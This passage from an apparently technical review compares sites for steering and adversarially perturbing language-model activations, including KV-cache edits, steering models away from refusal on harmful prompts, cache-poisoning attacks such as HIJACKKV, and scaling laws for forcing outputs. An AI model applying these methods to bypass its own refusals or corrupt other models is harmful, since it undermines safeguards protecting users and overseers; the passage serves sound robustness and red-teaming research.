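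The second arm is also ambiguous. The text calls it the output of the MLP block, but the results table calls it the residual stream. The distinction matters because STARS computes the size and direction of its vectors from the activations at the site.

### Pain, pleasure and a choice of digits

Among the studies that favour attention, Bianco and Shiller's *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. They asked Gemma-2-9B-it to pick 1, 2 or 3 to maximise points, and attached a described pain or pleasure to one of the digits. They measured the difference between the logits (the raw scores before they become probabilities) for "2" and "3", which was 1.25 without steering. They steered the model by adding a vector at the final prompt position. This vector was the difference between mean activations on pleasure and pain prompts, normalised to unit length and multiplied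 by a strength between −200 and 200.

At the attention output of layer 14, steering moved the margin by as much as +2.00 and −2.19. In the residual stream leaving layer 15, the largest changes were +0.94 and −1.56. Bianco and Shiller conclude that attention outputs in late layers are a particularly effective place to steer. (They searched only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so "late" means late in that range.)

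The headline comparison uses two different layers, but a separate sweep over layers allows a comparison at the same layer. At full strength, the changes in the stream leaving layer 14 were +1.19 and −1.03, a total range of 2.2. The range at that layer's attention output was 4.2 with the same nominal perturbation sizes. Neither the choice of layer nor a relative budget explains this gap.

The difference in effect between sites might come from the direction, which they estimated separately at each site. They did not add the attention direction to the stream to test this. In the stream leaving layer 15, they replaced the pleasure direction with one built from the model's output matrix, which raises the score of "2" relative to "3" by construction. This increased the total range from 2.5 to 109, a factor of more than 40. By comparison, changing both the site and the direction within layer 14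 roughly doubled the effect.

Gemma 2 normalizes the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. If the perturbation was added before that normalization, a strength of 200 would not have changed the stream by 200.

### Which findings survive

| Comparison | Same layer? | Same absolute size? | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosco and Srinivasan, matched push in Mistral | Yes, one MLP apart | Yes | Yes |
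| Bosco and Srinivasan, attention and MLP outputs | Yes | Roughly, by chance | No |
| Genadi and colleagues | No | No | No |
| STARS | Not stated | No | No |
| Bianco and Shiller, within layer 14 | Yes, one MLP apart | Yes, unless the norm intervenes | No |

There is currently no good evidence that attention outputs are inherently easier to steer than the residual stream. None of the comparisons that favour attention hold the direction fixed, and the one comparison that does hold it fixed shows no clear difference. The STARS result is weak evidence about injection sites once we account for the budget. The gap in Bianco and Shiller's study is credible enough to justify a follow-up, but it comes from one model and one narrow task.

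The claim that the direction's source matters is much better supported. The source had the largest effect in the matched experiment, and it plausibly explains the sycophancy result. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also supports the claim. It kept the intervention fixed, varied only the hidden states used to build the direction, and found that steering depended strongly on them. The best sources were states that reflected what the model was about to do. States taken from text that merely contained the desired answer gave mixed results.

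An attacker who searches for adversarial perturbations by gradient descent does not estimate a direction from average activations, so the factor that dominates these experiments largely does not apply. The remaining differences should be in budget and in which sublayers the perturbation passes through. Optimised perturbations at the attention output and at the end of the same block should therefore be closer in strength than the steering results suggest, but none of these four studies tested this.

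### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The first thing to control is the direction. With two sites, a researcher can estimate a direction at each and add each direction at both, which gives four arrangements. Bosco and Srinivasan ran three. The fourth would add the stream direction at the attention output, showing whether that direction is poor everywhere or only where they tried it. For optimised perturbations, the equivalent control is equal search effort, meaning the same loss, number of steps and number of restarts at each site.

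A perturbation's size should be measured as the length of the change that reaches the residual stream, after any output projection or norm, and it should be the same at every token. Sites should be compared over a range of sizes, with coherence measured at each, because the same site can look excellent at one size and terrible at another. When Bosco and Srinivasan perturbed the stream by 20% of its length in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers, attack success fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. At 30%, success rose to 88.3%, and nearly all the replies were still coherent.

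A comparison between sites has to match depth and the number of layers perturbed as closely as the architecture allows, because even neighbouring layers can have opposite effects. In Bianco and Shiller's sweep, the full positive push raised the margin by 1.19 at layer 14 and lowered it by 0.69 at layer 13. The comparison should also match tuning, because a site tuned by a search over layers, heads and strengths has an advantage over one tested at a few default settings.

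Each site also needs a random vector of the same size as a control. At one of RWKV-6's sublayer outputs, adding a random vector raised attack success from 47.5% to 82.5% while the text stayed coherent, so a change in behaviour alone does not show that the chosen direction caused it.

Finally, the samples have to be larger. If the true rates at two sites were 15% and 23%, as in the Mistral experiment, a study with independent samples would need about 370 prompts per site to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same prompts at both sites and comparing the results prompt by prompt would usually reduce that number.

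## Perturbing keys and values

A vector added to the attention output or the MLP output goes straight into the residual stream, but a vector added to a key or a value affects the stream only through an attention head. The head scales a change to a value by an attention weight, while a change to a key alters the attention weights. Keys and values are also the only activations of earlier tokens that the model keeps, so a researcher can edit them after the model has processed the prompt.

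### What a head does with the change

Take one head and one query, and drop the query's index. The head's result is

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Adding δv to a single value vⱼ leaves the weights alone and moves the result by

Δo = aⱼδv

The researcher can choose any direction for δv, but the token's attention weight scales its effect on the head's output. If the weight is 0.05, a unit change to the token's value vector moves the output by 0.05.

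A key acts through its score. Adding δk to kⱼ changes the score by s = q·δk/√d, where d is the head's dimension. After the softmax, the token's weight is

aⱼ′ = aⱼeˢ / (1 − aⱼ + aⱼeˢ)

and all the other weights shrink or grow by a common factor. Let r be the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by the attention they receive. Then o = aⱼvⱼ + (1 − aⱼ)r, and the result moves by

Δo = (aⱼ′ − aⱼ)(vⱼ − r)

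So perturbing one key only slides the result along the line between r and vⱼ. However large the perturbation is, the result can't leave that line or go past either end. For a token that starts with 5% of the attention:

| Score change s | New weight | Movement, as a share of the distance from r to vⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.003 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

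A value perturbation would have to be about nine times as long as the distance from r to vⱼ to match the third row. If the query's entries have a root mean square of 1, changing the score by 3 takes a key perturbation of length only 3 along the query. Lowering the score achieves little here, because the token started with only 5% of the attention.

A key perturbation that raises a token's attention weight also amplifies changes to that token's value. Once the weight has risen from 0.05 to 0.51, a unit change to the value moves the result by 0.51 instead of 0.05.

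Searching for these perturbations by gradient descent has a complication. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss at the head's result oᵢ, and sum over the positions i that attend to token j:

∂L/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ gᵢ

∂L/∂kⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ [gᵢ · (vⱼ − oᵢ)] qᵢ/√d

Both gradients contain the attention weight, so both are small for a token that gets little attention. This is accurate for values, because the effect of perturbing them is proportional to the weight, but misleading for keys. In the example, the gradient at the start predicts that s = 3 would move the result 0.14 of the way from r to vⱼ, less than a third of the true figure. A search that starts from zero may therefore miss effective perturbations to keys.

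*FAD-KV* (2026), which studies the errors that cache compression introduces, bounds the case where every key and value changes at once. If no key moves by more than E_k and no value by more than E_v, the head's result moves by at most

2V̂Q·E_k/√d + E_v

where Q is a limit on the length of the query and V̂ a limit on the length of the altered values. The second term contains no attention weight because the weights sum to one. The first term depends on how long the queries and values are. A norm budget of 1 on keys and a norm budget of 1 on values therefore allow quite different amounts of change, and the ratio between them varies from head to head.

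### Editing the cache after prefill

Timing matters more when perturbing keys and values than at the other sites. Perturbing a key or value during prefill changes what higher layers cache for the edited token and later ones, so the effect spreads through the rest of the prompt much as a perturbation of the residual stream does.

Editing a cached key or value after prefill changes much less than editing it during prefill. The edited token's residual stream and the cached entries of all other prompt tokens stay the same. Only queries computed later can attend to the edited entry, but they do so at every decoding step, so one edit lasts for the whole reply. Perturbing the residual stream at a prompt position would have no effect then, because later tokens attend only to the cached keys and values.

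Editing the KV cache after prefill normally doesn't affect the first generated token, because the model has already predicted it at the final prompt position. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) solves this by appending a neutral token, such as a newline, to the prompt. The model then predicts the first generated token from the appended token's position, which attends to the edited cache entry.

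Belitsky and colleagues also argue that cache edits are more stable than repeatedly steering the residual stream, because a cached entry passes through no further layers, so edits in different layers can't build on each other. This holds for the edited entries, but the edits can still build on each other in the tokens that attend to them. A generated token's residual stream collects a contribution from every edited layer, and the token then adds its own altered keys and values to the cache.

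A cache edit is also easy to erase. Because unedited keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, Qasim and colleagues propose saving memory by discarding cached entries and recomputing them when needed. Doing so would replace the edited entries with clean ones.

### Rotary position encoding

Most current models use rotary position encoding, which encodes token positions by rotating queries and keys but not values. In the formulas given by *KVBoost* (2026), a system for reusing cached text, the key at position j becomes Rʲk and the query at position i becomes Rⁱq, where R is a rotation matrix. Their dot product is q·(Rʲ⁻ⁱk), which depends on the two positions only through their difference. The cache stores keys after rotation, so a key cached at position 50 needs a further rotation by R¹⁰⁰⁰ before it can be used at position 1,050.

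This affects how long a key perturbation keeps working. A vector δ added to a cached key changes the score for a query at position i by

q·(R⁻ⁱδ)/√d

so its effect changes as the reply gets longer. The rotation acts on pairs of entries, and each pair turns at its own speed. In the original design, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. A perturbation in that pair that raises the score for one query will lower it for a similar query three tokens later. The slowest pairs hardly turn over thousands of tokens. A key edit that is meant to last has to lie mostly in the slow pairs, but a value edit has no such restriction.

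### Shared heads and free dimensions

Many newer models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads in each layer, while the older Llama-2-7B has 32 of each. All heads in both models have 128 dimensions. The table shows how many numbers a researcher can set for one token in one layer.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
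|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Keys | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Values | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Keys and values together | 2,048 | 8,192 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, a token's keys and values at each layer have 2,048 dimensions in total, half as many as the stream's 4,096. A perturbation of the stream entering the layer could therefore produce almost any moderate change to the keys and values there, though it would also change the token's query and everything downstream. In Llama-2-7B, the keys and values have 8,192 dimensions, which the stream can't set independently, so a direct edit can reach combinations of keys and values that no perturbation of the stream at that layer can.

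These counts are for a single layer. After prefill, a researcher can edit the cache in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once, which gives 65,536 free numbers per token, sixteen times as many as the stream has at one layer.

Sharing also makes edits less precise. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each key and value. If one value changes by δv, each of the four heads multiplies δv by its own attention weight and its own slice of the output matrix, and the attention output changes by the sum. The researcher can't change the value for one head without changing it for the other three. Editing a key also changes four scores at once, and may raise some while lowering others.

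Some key dimensions matter more than others. Qasim and colleagues analysed the matrix that combines each head's query and key projections. On average, 27% to 33% of the head's dimensions accounted for 90% of the matrix's spectral energy, a measure of how strongly it responds in each direction. If Llama-3.1-8B is similar, about 35 to 42 of the 128 dimensions in a key account for 90% of the energy, and perturbing the others as well would waste most of the perturbation budget.

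### Optimised perturbations

The most direct evidence on optimised perturbations is one sentence from Casper and colleagues. When they trained Llama-2-7b-chat with latent adversarial training, they tried perturbing the residual stream, queries, keys and values, and consistently got the best results from the residual stream. They published no figures for this comparison.

The result is plausible because perturbing the stream changes the queries, keys and values of the next attention sublayer together, and part of the change also reaches later layers without going through attention. In this model the keys alone have as many dimensions as the stream, so a shortage of dimensions probably doesn't explain the result.

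But we can't infer much about attack strength from the remark. The experiments measured how well the trained model kept its good behaviour and lost its bad behaviour, and a stronger attack during training doesn't always produce a better model. Casper and colleagues also don't say how they set the budgets for keys and values. If they used the same number as for the stream, the comparison has the problem that the *FAD-KV* bound exposes.

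*Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) perturbs only cached keys, usually in a single layer and mostly with random noise, deletion or rotation. Rotating the keys of GPT-2 Medium without changing their length cut next-token accuracy by 16.7% and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 130.6%. The effect depended heavily on the task. On a question-answering benchmark where the answer is a span of the given text, the F1 score fell from 77.4 to 7.2, while strong perturbations reduced accuracy on a sentiment classification task by a little over 23%. Answering from a passage requires attending to particular tokens, so it makes sense that damaged keys hurt it more.

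These results show that corrupting keys can break a model, which is much easier than steering it towards a chosen output. The paper does include an algorithm for optimised key perturbations, but as printed it applies the norm limit to the gradient at each step and not to the accumulated perturbation, so the final perturbation can exceed the stated budget. The study did not perturb values, so its results don't show whether keys or values are the better target.

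### Steering through values

Fixed steering vectors have given clearer results, and most of the successful ones act on values. Belitsky and colleagues built vectors from pairs of prompts containing the same examples, one with worked reasoning and the other with answers only. They averaged the differences between the two prompts' keys, and between their values, at the final prompt token. They then added the resulting vectors once, after prefill, at one position in every layer.

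The edit clearly had a lasting effect. Averaged over four reasoning benchmarks, replies from Llama-3.2-1B grew from 122 to 291 tokens, and replies from SmolLM2-360M grew from 74 to 294. Accuracy gains were modest. Across six models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose in 20 of 24 cases, and the average gain over all 24 was 1.3 percentage points. Ordinary steering of the residual stream gained 0.3 points on average and did worse than cache steering in 19 cases.

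That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the injection site, because stream steering acted on one layer at every generated token, while cache steering acted on all layers at one prompt position. The two methods also had separate searches for their settings, and their perturbations weren't matched in size.

Although the method can edit both keys and values, the search set the key coefficient to zero for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. It set the value coefficients between 1 and 10. In a separate test with Llama-3.2-1B on science questions, accuracy peaked at a value coefficient of about 6 and a key coefficient of 0.3. The algebra predicts large value coefficients for an edit at a single position, because the attention weight shrinks the edit before it reaches the residual stream.

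Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, reports that arithmetic on keys fails outright. The goal was to make models write more defensive code, with error handling and input checks. Pustovit ran pairs of careful and careless code examples through the model, took the difference between their cached entries, and added a multiple α of it to a fresh cache. When the edit included keys, only 27% of outputs were coherent at α = 1. With values alone, all outputs were coherent at that strength, and the following results were possible on a scale from 0 to 9:

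| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| Best value steering | 1.93 | 2.47 |
| Same examples as text in the prompt | 3.67 | 3.80 |

Value steering was about half as good as putting the examples in the prompt. The scores come from only 15 coding tasks and vary between runs. In a second experiment with Qwen at the same strength, the score rose from 0.40 to 1.27.

Editing only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect in Qwen and 92% of the full score in Llama. Editing the last third did almost nothing in either model.

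Strong value steering also made the model less accurate. In another test, Pustovit stored facts in Qwen's cache while steering the model towards a formal style. Up to α = 0.7, the model answered 72% to 73% of questions correctly, as it did without steering. At α = 2, accuracy fell to 40.5%.

Pustovit attributes the failure of key arithmetic to rotary encoding. Keys from different positions carry different rotations, so their sum doesn't correspond to a key at any position. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. When Pustovit joined two caches without correcting their positions, every key still had a valid rotation, though for the wrong position, and accuracy on a question-answering task fell only from 84% to 78%. Adding keys together may therefore do much more harm than misplacing them.

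Another possible explanation is that the push was too strong. The softmax turns additive changes in scores into multiplicative changes in attention weights, and Belitsky and colleagues found that the best key coefficient was a small fraction of the best value coefficient. Repeating the experiment with smaller α, or undoing the rotation before the arithmetic, would help distinguish the two explanations. Pustovit leaves open whether the problem is specific to models with rotary encoding.

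Multiplying a key by a constant avoids the rotation problem, because the order of scaling and rotation doesn't affect the result. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) compares scaling keys with scaling values to make models follow instructions. Both helped, and scaling keys worked better across a range of scale factors. The same factor is a stronger intervention on keys, since multiplying a score of 4 by 1.5 raises the token's odds of attention about sevenfold, while multiplying a value by 1.5 raises its contribution by only half. But this difference in strength may not fully explain the advantage, because keys did better throughout the range. The result still rules out a general claim that keys are a bad place to intervene.

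Scaling values can also have large effects. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, studied prompts in which the user's instruction contradicts the system prompt, for example by asking for French when the system prompt requires English. In heads where the user's instruction contributed more to the first generated token than the system prompt did, they enlarged the cached values of the system prompt and shrank those of the user's instruction. The share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt rose from 6.8% to 83.5% in one test. In another, Llama-3.1-70B's share rose from 4.9% to 92.0%.

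Zeng and colleagues point out that multiplying a value by m affects the head's output in the same way as multiplying the token's attention weight by m without rescaling the other weights. The other tokens' contributions stay the same, which isn't true when a key changes. Zeng and colleagues' edits could only strengthen or weaken what each token already contributed, so their results don't show what a value perturbation in a freely chosen direction could do.

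### How much steering passes through attention scores

Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores in one experiment, and they also ran a version that froze the values instead. They added their steering vector to the residual stream, so it could act through either. At each decoding step, they first ran the model without steering and saved either its attention weights or its value vectors. They then ran it with steering, using the saved weights or vectors in every layer. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful prompts when the model was steered away from refusal.

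| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering intact | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| Attention weights frozen | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| Values frozen | 6% | 25% | 33% |

Averaged over these prompts and a set of harmless ones, freezing the values reduced steering performance by 64%, compared with 8.83% for freezing the attention weights. Freezing the attention weights had a larger effect on harmful prompts in two of the three models, with losses of 13 to 15 percentage points. Still, most of the effect clearly came through the values. When Cheng and colleagues ranked the network's connections by importance, almost none of the top ones led into queries or keys.

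The experiment doesn't show that keys are a weak site for an attacker, because it added the same steering vector at every position. If every key shifts by the same δk, every score for a given query shifts by q·δk/√d, and the softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. Most of the vector's effect on the keys therefore cancelled out, though normalisation and rotary encoding keep the cancellation from being exact. The same shift applied to all values passes through the head in full. An optimised perturbation can change one token's key and leave the others alone, which the experiment didn't test. This is the case where a score change of 3 moved the weight from 0.05 to 0.51.

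### Replacing stretches of the cache

Some researchers have replaced whole blocks of cached entries. These changes are much larger than a norm budget normally allows, but they give some idea of what the cache controls.

Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, asked four Qwen3 models to explain how to make espresso. Partway through the reply, they overwrote the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of the key-value cache with entries from a text about the life of a star, a method they call History Swapping. The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, and all 64 involved overwriting every layer. Overwriting only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic. Judging by the total, a third of the configurations probably covered all layers, which would mean that full overwrites changed the topic in 64 of 108.

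This doesn't show that an edit has to cover every layer. Ganesh and colleagues didn't test overwriting between 25% and 100% of the layers, and their partial overwrites always missed the middle of the network, where Pustovit's value steering had its effect. They also used only one pair of topics.

The effect didn't change steadily with the size of the overwrite. In one series with Qwen3-8B, overwriting 25% of the cache changed the topic after about 800 tokens, overwriting 50% made the model repeat itself until it ran out of tokens, and overwriting 75% changed the topic immediately. Rotary encoding may be part of the reason. The printed algorithm copies entries from the start of the star text into later positions without correcting the rotation, so the new keys encode the wrong positions. The models often produced a summary table of espresso variables near the end even after most of the cache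 had changed, presumably because the remaining entries still held the original request.

Ordinary text can also produce altered cache entries. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) examined systems that cache a passage once and reuse the entries whenever it reappears. It found that a passage's keys differ by about 50%, and its values by about 25%, depending on the text before it. Random noise of 20% was enough to change the model's output. Position may explain some of the gap between keys and values, because a longer prefix rotates the passage's keys but not its values.

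Zhang and colleagues then optimised the text before a harmless passage so that the passage's cached entries would lead the model to a wrong answer chosen in advance. That text was absent when the model answered. When the altered entries made up 30% of the context, Llama-3.1-8B gave the chosen answer to every question they counted from one benchmark. When the system recomputed a tenth of the reused tokens, the rate was between 85% and 94%, depending on how it selected them. Cached entries for a few innocuous tokens can thus determine an answer, even when they come from a real prompt rather than from editing the cache.

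In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) asked whether such an influence can move on to later tokens. They optimised the pixels of an image shown to Qwen3-VL-8B at the start of a conversation to make a later question produce a chosen answer. When that question was asked, no token could attend to the image. To locate the influence, they kept the conversation's text fixed and assembled caches from two runs, one with the altered image and one with the original. The table gives success rates among the cases where the full attack worked.

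| Entries taken from the run with the altered image | Image optimised for removal just before the final question | Image optimised for removal after the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| First turn and later turns | 100% | 100% |
| First turn only | 7% | 76% |
| Later turns only | 20% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

With the text held constant, the attack worked only through cached entries, and rebuilding the cache with the original image completely removed its effect. Which entries carried the influence depended on the optimisation objective. If the objective required the image to be removed after the first turn, the entries from that turn were usually enough, but if the image stayed visible until the final question, the attack needed entries from the whole conversation.

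This bears on the claim by Belitsky and colleagues that cache edits don't compound. The cache entries of later tokens can preserve an influence after its source is gone, so restoring the original entries wouldn't necessarily undo an edit once the model has generated text. But later entries don't preserve the influence by default. An earlier version of the attack, optimised with the image always visible, never produced the chosen answer once the image was hidden.

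## How control over the output grows with the number of perturbed positions

Each extra position lets an attacker choose one more number for every dimension of the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, that means 4,096 numbers at one position and 204,800 at fifty. The best perturbation of fifty positions is at least as good as the best perturbation of one of them, because the attacker can always leave the other forty-nine unperturbed. How much better it is depends on the norm budget, the quality of the search and what the attacker wants the model to write.

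Adding the same steering vector at fifty positions increases the norm of the total perturbation, but there are still only 4,096 numbers to choose.

### One budget per position, or one for all

If each of n = 50 positions has its own budget of ε = 6 and every vector uses its full budget, the total length is 6√50, or about 42. If the positions share a single budget of 6, the total length stays at 6, and an even split gives each position about 0.85.

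For small perturbations, the loss changes by the sum of gᵢ·δᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at position i and δᵢ the vector added there. The largest possible change is

ε Σᵢ‖gᵢ‖ with a separate budget for each position

ε √(Σᵢ‖gᵢ‖²) with one shared budget

If all the gradients have the same length g, this gives:

| Arrangement | Length at each position | Total length | Largest change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
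| 1 position, budget 6 | 6 | 6 | 6g |
| 50 positions, shared budget 6 | 0.85 | 6 | 42g |
| 1 position, budget 42 | 42 | 42 | 42g |
| 50 positions, budget 6 each | 6 | 42 | 300g |

The effect grows in proportion to n with separate budgets, but only with √n when the budget is shared. Spreading a perturbation over more positions helps even when its total length stays the same, as the last two rows show. These results assume equal gradients across positions. If one position has almost the whole gradient, a shared budget is best used almost entirely there, and the other positions add little.

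A separate budget for each position also favours attacks on long prompts. Perturbing every token of a 200-token prompt allows a total perturbation with twice the Euclidean norm allowed for a 50-token prompt. An experiment that compares one position with all prompt positions at the same ε therefore changes both the number of free parameters and the total size of the perturbation.

### Forcing an exact continuation

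Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how control grows with the number of positions when nothing limits the size of the perturbation. The task was to make a model write an exact sequence of random tokens:

1. Draw a random context and a random target of t tokens.
2. Add a perturbation to the first a tokens of the context, right after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into the vectors that enter the first block.
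3. Adjust the perturbation by gradient descent, for 300 steps in most runs, to make each target token more likely given the ones before it.
4. Count a success if the model, always choosing its most likely token, writes the whole target.

Short targets almost always succeed and long ones almost always fail. Fort fitted a curve to the success rates and read off t_max, the target length at which half the attempts succeed. The results followed a simple law:

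t_max = κfa/n

Here a is the number of perturbed tokens, and f is the fraction of each vector's dimensions that the attacker may change. The symbol n, which counted positions earlier, is now the number of different context-target pairs that a single perturbation must work for at once. Fort calls κ the attack multiplier. It is the number of output tokens that an attacker can determine by fully controlling one position in a given model. With one pair and all dimensions available, the law reduces to t_max = κa, so doubling the number of perturbed positions doubles the number of output tokens the attacker can control.

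In Pythia-1.4B, Fort varied a from 1 to 8 and also tried smaller values of f and larger values of n. The results all fell close to one line when plotted against fa/n. Halving the number of perturbed dimensions at each position reduced control about as much as halving the number of positions, as we should expect if control depends on how many numbers the attacker can choose.

| Model | Dimensions | Attack multiplier κ | Dimensions per controlled token |
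|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |

The paper's text also gives a value of about 119 for Pythia-1.4B. That estimate comes from the runs that varied only a and n, while 128.4 comes from a fit that includes the runs with fewer dimensions.

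Each number in these activations has 16 bits, and picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. In principle, one dimension could determine one token, but the Pythia models needed 15 to 24 dimensions per token. Fort calls this ratio surprisingly constant and takes it as support for a geometric theory, in which an attack succeeds when the attacker controls enough input dimensions relative to the output they want to control.

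The ratio varies between models. Pythia-2.8B has more dimensions than Pythia-1.4B but a lower multiplier. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and width, yet one position controls almost twice as many tokens in Phi-1.5. Something other than width, perhaps training, must account for that difference.

The meaning of the 50% threshold is also somewhat uncertain. The main text defines success as reproducing the whole target, but the captions describe the plotted quantity as the fraction of target tokens the model got right. The second measure is looser, because a model can get half the tokens right without reproducing the target.

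### Replacing tokens instead

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M through its text input. The attack replaced the first a tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, in order, by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. It took about 12 replaced tokens to force one target token, 17 to force two, and 33 to force four. On average, the attacker had to control about 8 input tokens for each output token. Perturbing the activations at a single position controlled 24 output tokens, making it about 200 times as strong per position.

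The geometric theory predicts this kind of gap between token and activation attacks. Choosing a token gives the attacker 15.6 bits, while choosing a 512-dimensional vector gives 8,192, about 525 times as many. The measured gap is smaller, so each bit of token choice had about 2.6 times the effect of a bit of activation. Fort finds this unsurprising because the model learned to respond to tokens, not arbitrary vectors. The true gap may be smaller still, because the search fixed each token once and never revised it, so it probably missed better combinations.

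### Distance from the target

In the standard runs, the perturbed tokens made up the entire context. To test whether control fades with distance, Fort put random tokens between the perturbed token and the target in Pythia-70M. Up to about 100 tokens of separation made no visible difference. Beyond that, the multiplier fell in proportion to the logarithm of the context length. At 2,000 tokens, almost the whole context window, it was about 8, a third of its value at short distances.

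Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) later found no decline with distance. In *Progressive Cramming*, they optimised one input vector to make SmolLM2-1.7B reproduce a passage from a book, and placed up to 1,024 tokens of the preceding text between the vector and the passage. The vector controlled 335 tokens with nothing in between and about 360 at every other distance they tried. Their model was much larger, their text was real, and their search ran for up to 10,000 steps. Any of these could explain the difference, so the decline in Pythia-70M may not be typical.

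Both experiments put the perturbation at or near the start of the sequence. Every later token can attend to that position, and language models often give the first tokens a lot of attention whatever they contain. Perturbing a position in the middle of a prompt might give less control over the output, but neither experiment tested this.

### Later tests of the law

With no limit on its size, a perturbation can turn an embedding into any vector at all, so the original token stops mattering. Fort's standard experiment is therefore nearly the same as optimising a few input vectors from scratch, which others have since done to find out how much text a vector can hold. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, put trained vectors in front of a text and measured the longest text on which the model predicted at least 99% of tokens correctly.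 Tarasov and colleagues required every token to be correct, and lengthened the target one token at a time until the search failed. For a single vector, the three experiments gave these lengths:

| Model | Fort: random tokens, 50% threshold | Kuratov and colleagues: random words, 99% of tokens | Tarasov and colleagues: book text, every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 36 | 65 | 11 |
| Pythia-410M | 70 | 72 | 102 |
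| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 139 | 544 |

The first two columns agree fairly well for the two larger models. In the last column, control grows about fiftyfold from the smallest model to the largest while the width grows less than threefold, so a multiplier proportional to width can't explain the increase.

The 99% threshold also overstates control. Tarasov and colleagues found that almost all the remaining errors are in the first two tokens. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of a text correctly when given the correct preceding tokens at each step. When it had to continue from its own output, only 0.4% of the tokens matched, because it went wrong at the start and never recovered.

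The evidence mostly supports Fort on how control grows with the number of vectors. Kuratov and colleagues tried 1 to 32 vectors in Pythia-160M and found that the number of tokens the vectors held grew nearly linearly, up to 2,016, where the model ran out of context. Growth in Llama-3.2-1B was somewhat less than linear. One vector held 512 tokens of book text, and sixteen held 7,168 instead of the 8,192 that linear growth would give.

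In theory, growth can't stay linear forever. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2025) proves that the number of input-output pairs a transformer can learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. It also proves that if the prompt's vectors have bounded norm, this number has a ceiling however many tokens the prompt contains. The theorem concerns remembered pairs rather than forced continuations, and it leaves out normalisation, so we can't use it to predict at how many positions growth in these experiments would stop being linear.

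### Why counting dimensions isn't enough

Models with the same number of dimensions can differ greatly in how many tokens fit into one vector. OPT-1.3B and OLMo-1B both have 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but Kuratov and colleagues fitted 116 tokens of random words into one vector in OPT and 249 in OLMo.

Control also depends on the model's depth. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, briefly trained each shortened model to repair it, and measured how many tokens one vector could control. One layer gave 119 tokens, eight gave 625, and the full 36 gave 774, with the same number of free dimensions each time. SmolLM2-1.7B was an exception, with 455 tokens from eight layers and 335 from the full model. The Qwen3-8B results raise the possibility that perturbing a late layer gives less control, since fewer layers remain to turn the vector into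 text. Fort reports that attacks on later layers worked equally well, but gives no figures.

Control also depends on which directions the perturbation can use. Tarasov and colleagues trained a shared set of 256 directions on 50 texts in SmolLM2-1.7B, froze it, and then optimised only the 256 coefficients for new texts. One vector then controlled 8.7 tokens on average. Since 256 is an eighth of the model's 2,048 dimensions, scaling down its usual 335 tokens in proportion would give about 42. Fort's factor f was accurate for randomly chosen dimensions in Pythia-1.4B, but it evidently doesn't apply to every restricted set.

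Perturbing more layers also adds free parameters. When Tarasov and colleagues trained a separate vector for every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, they used sixteen times as many parameters, and the exact limit rose about tenfold, from about 400 tokens to 4,096.

A perturbation can cover many positions with few free parameters. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) made models produce a whole text in one forward pass, with one input position for each output token. Two distinct vectors, one used at the first position and the other repeated at every other position, were enough to make Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 256 tokens almost perfectly.

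Copying a single vector to every position failed even on two tokens, with an average accuracy of 45%. When all the inputs are identical, attention averages identical values, so its output is the same whatever the weights. Llama's rotary encoding affects only those weights, so every position computes the same activations and predicts the same token. A steering vector added throughout an ordinary prompt doesn't have this problem because the underlying tokens differ, so this result shouldn't count as evidence against using one vector at many positions.

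### More positions make the search harder

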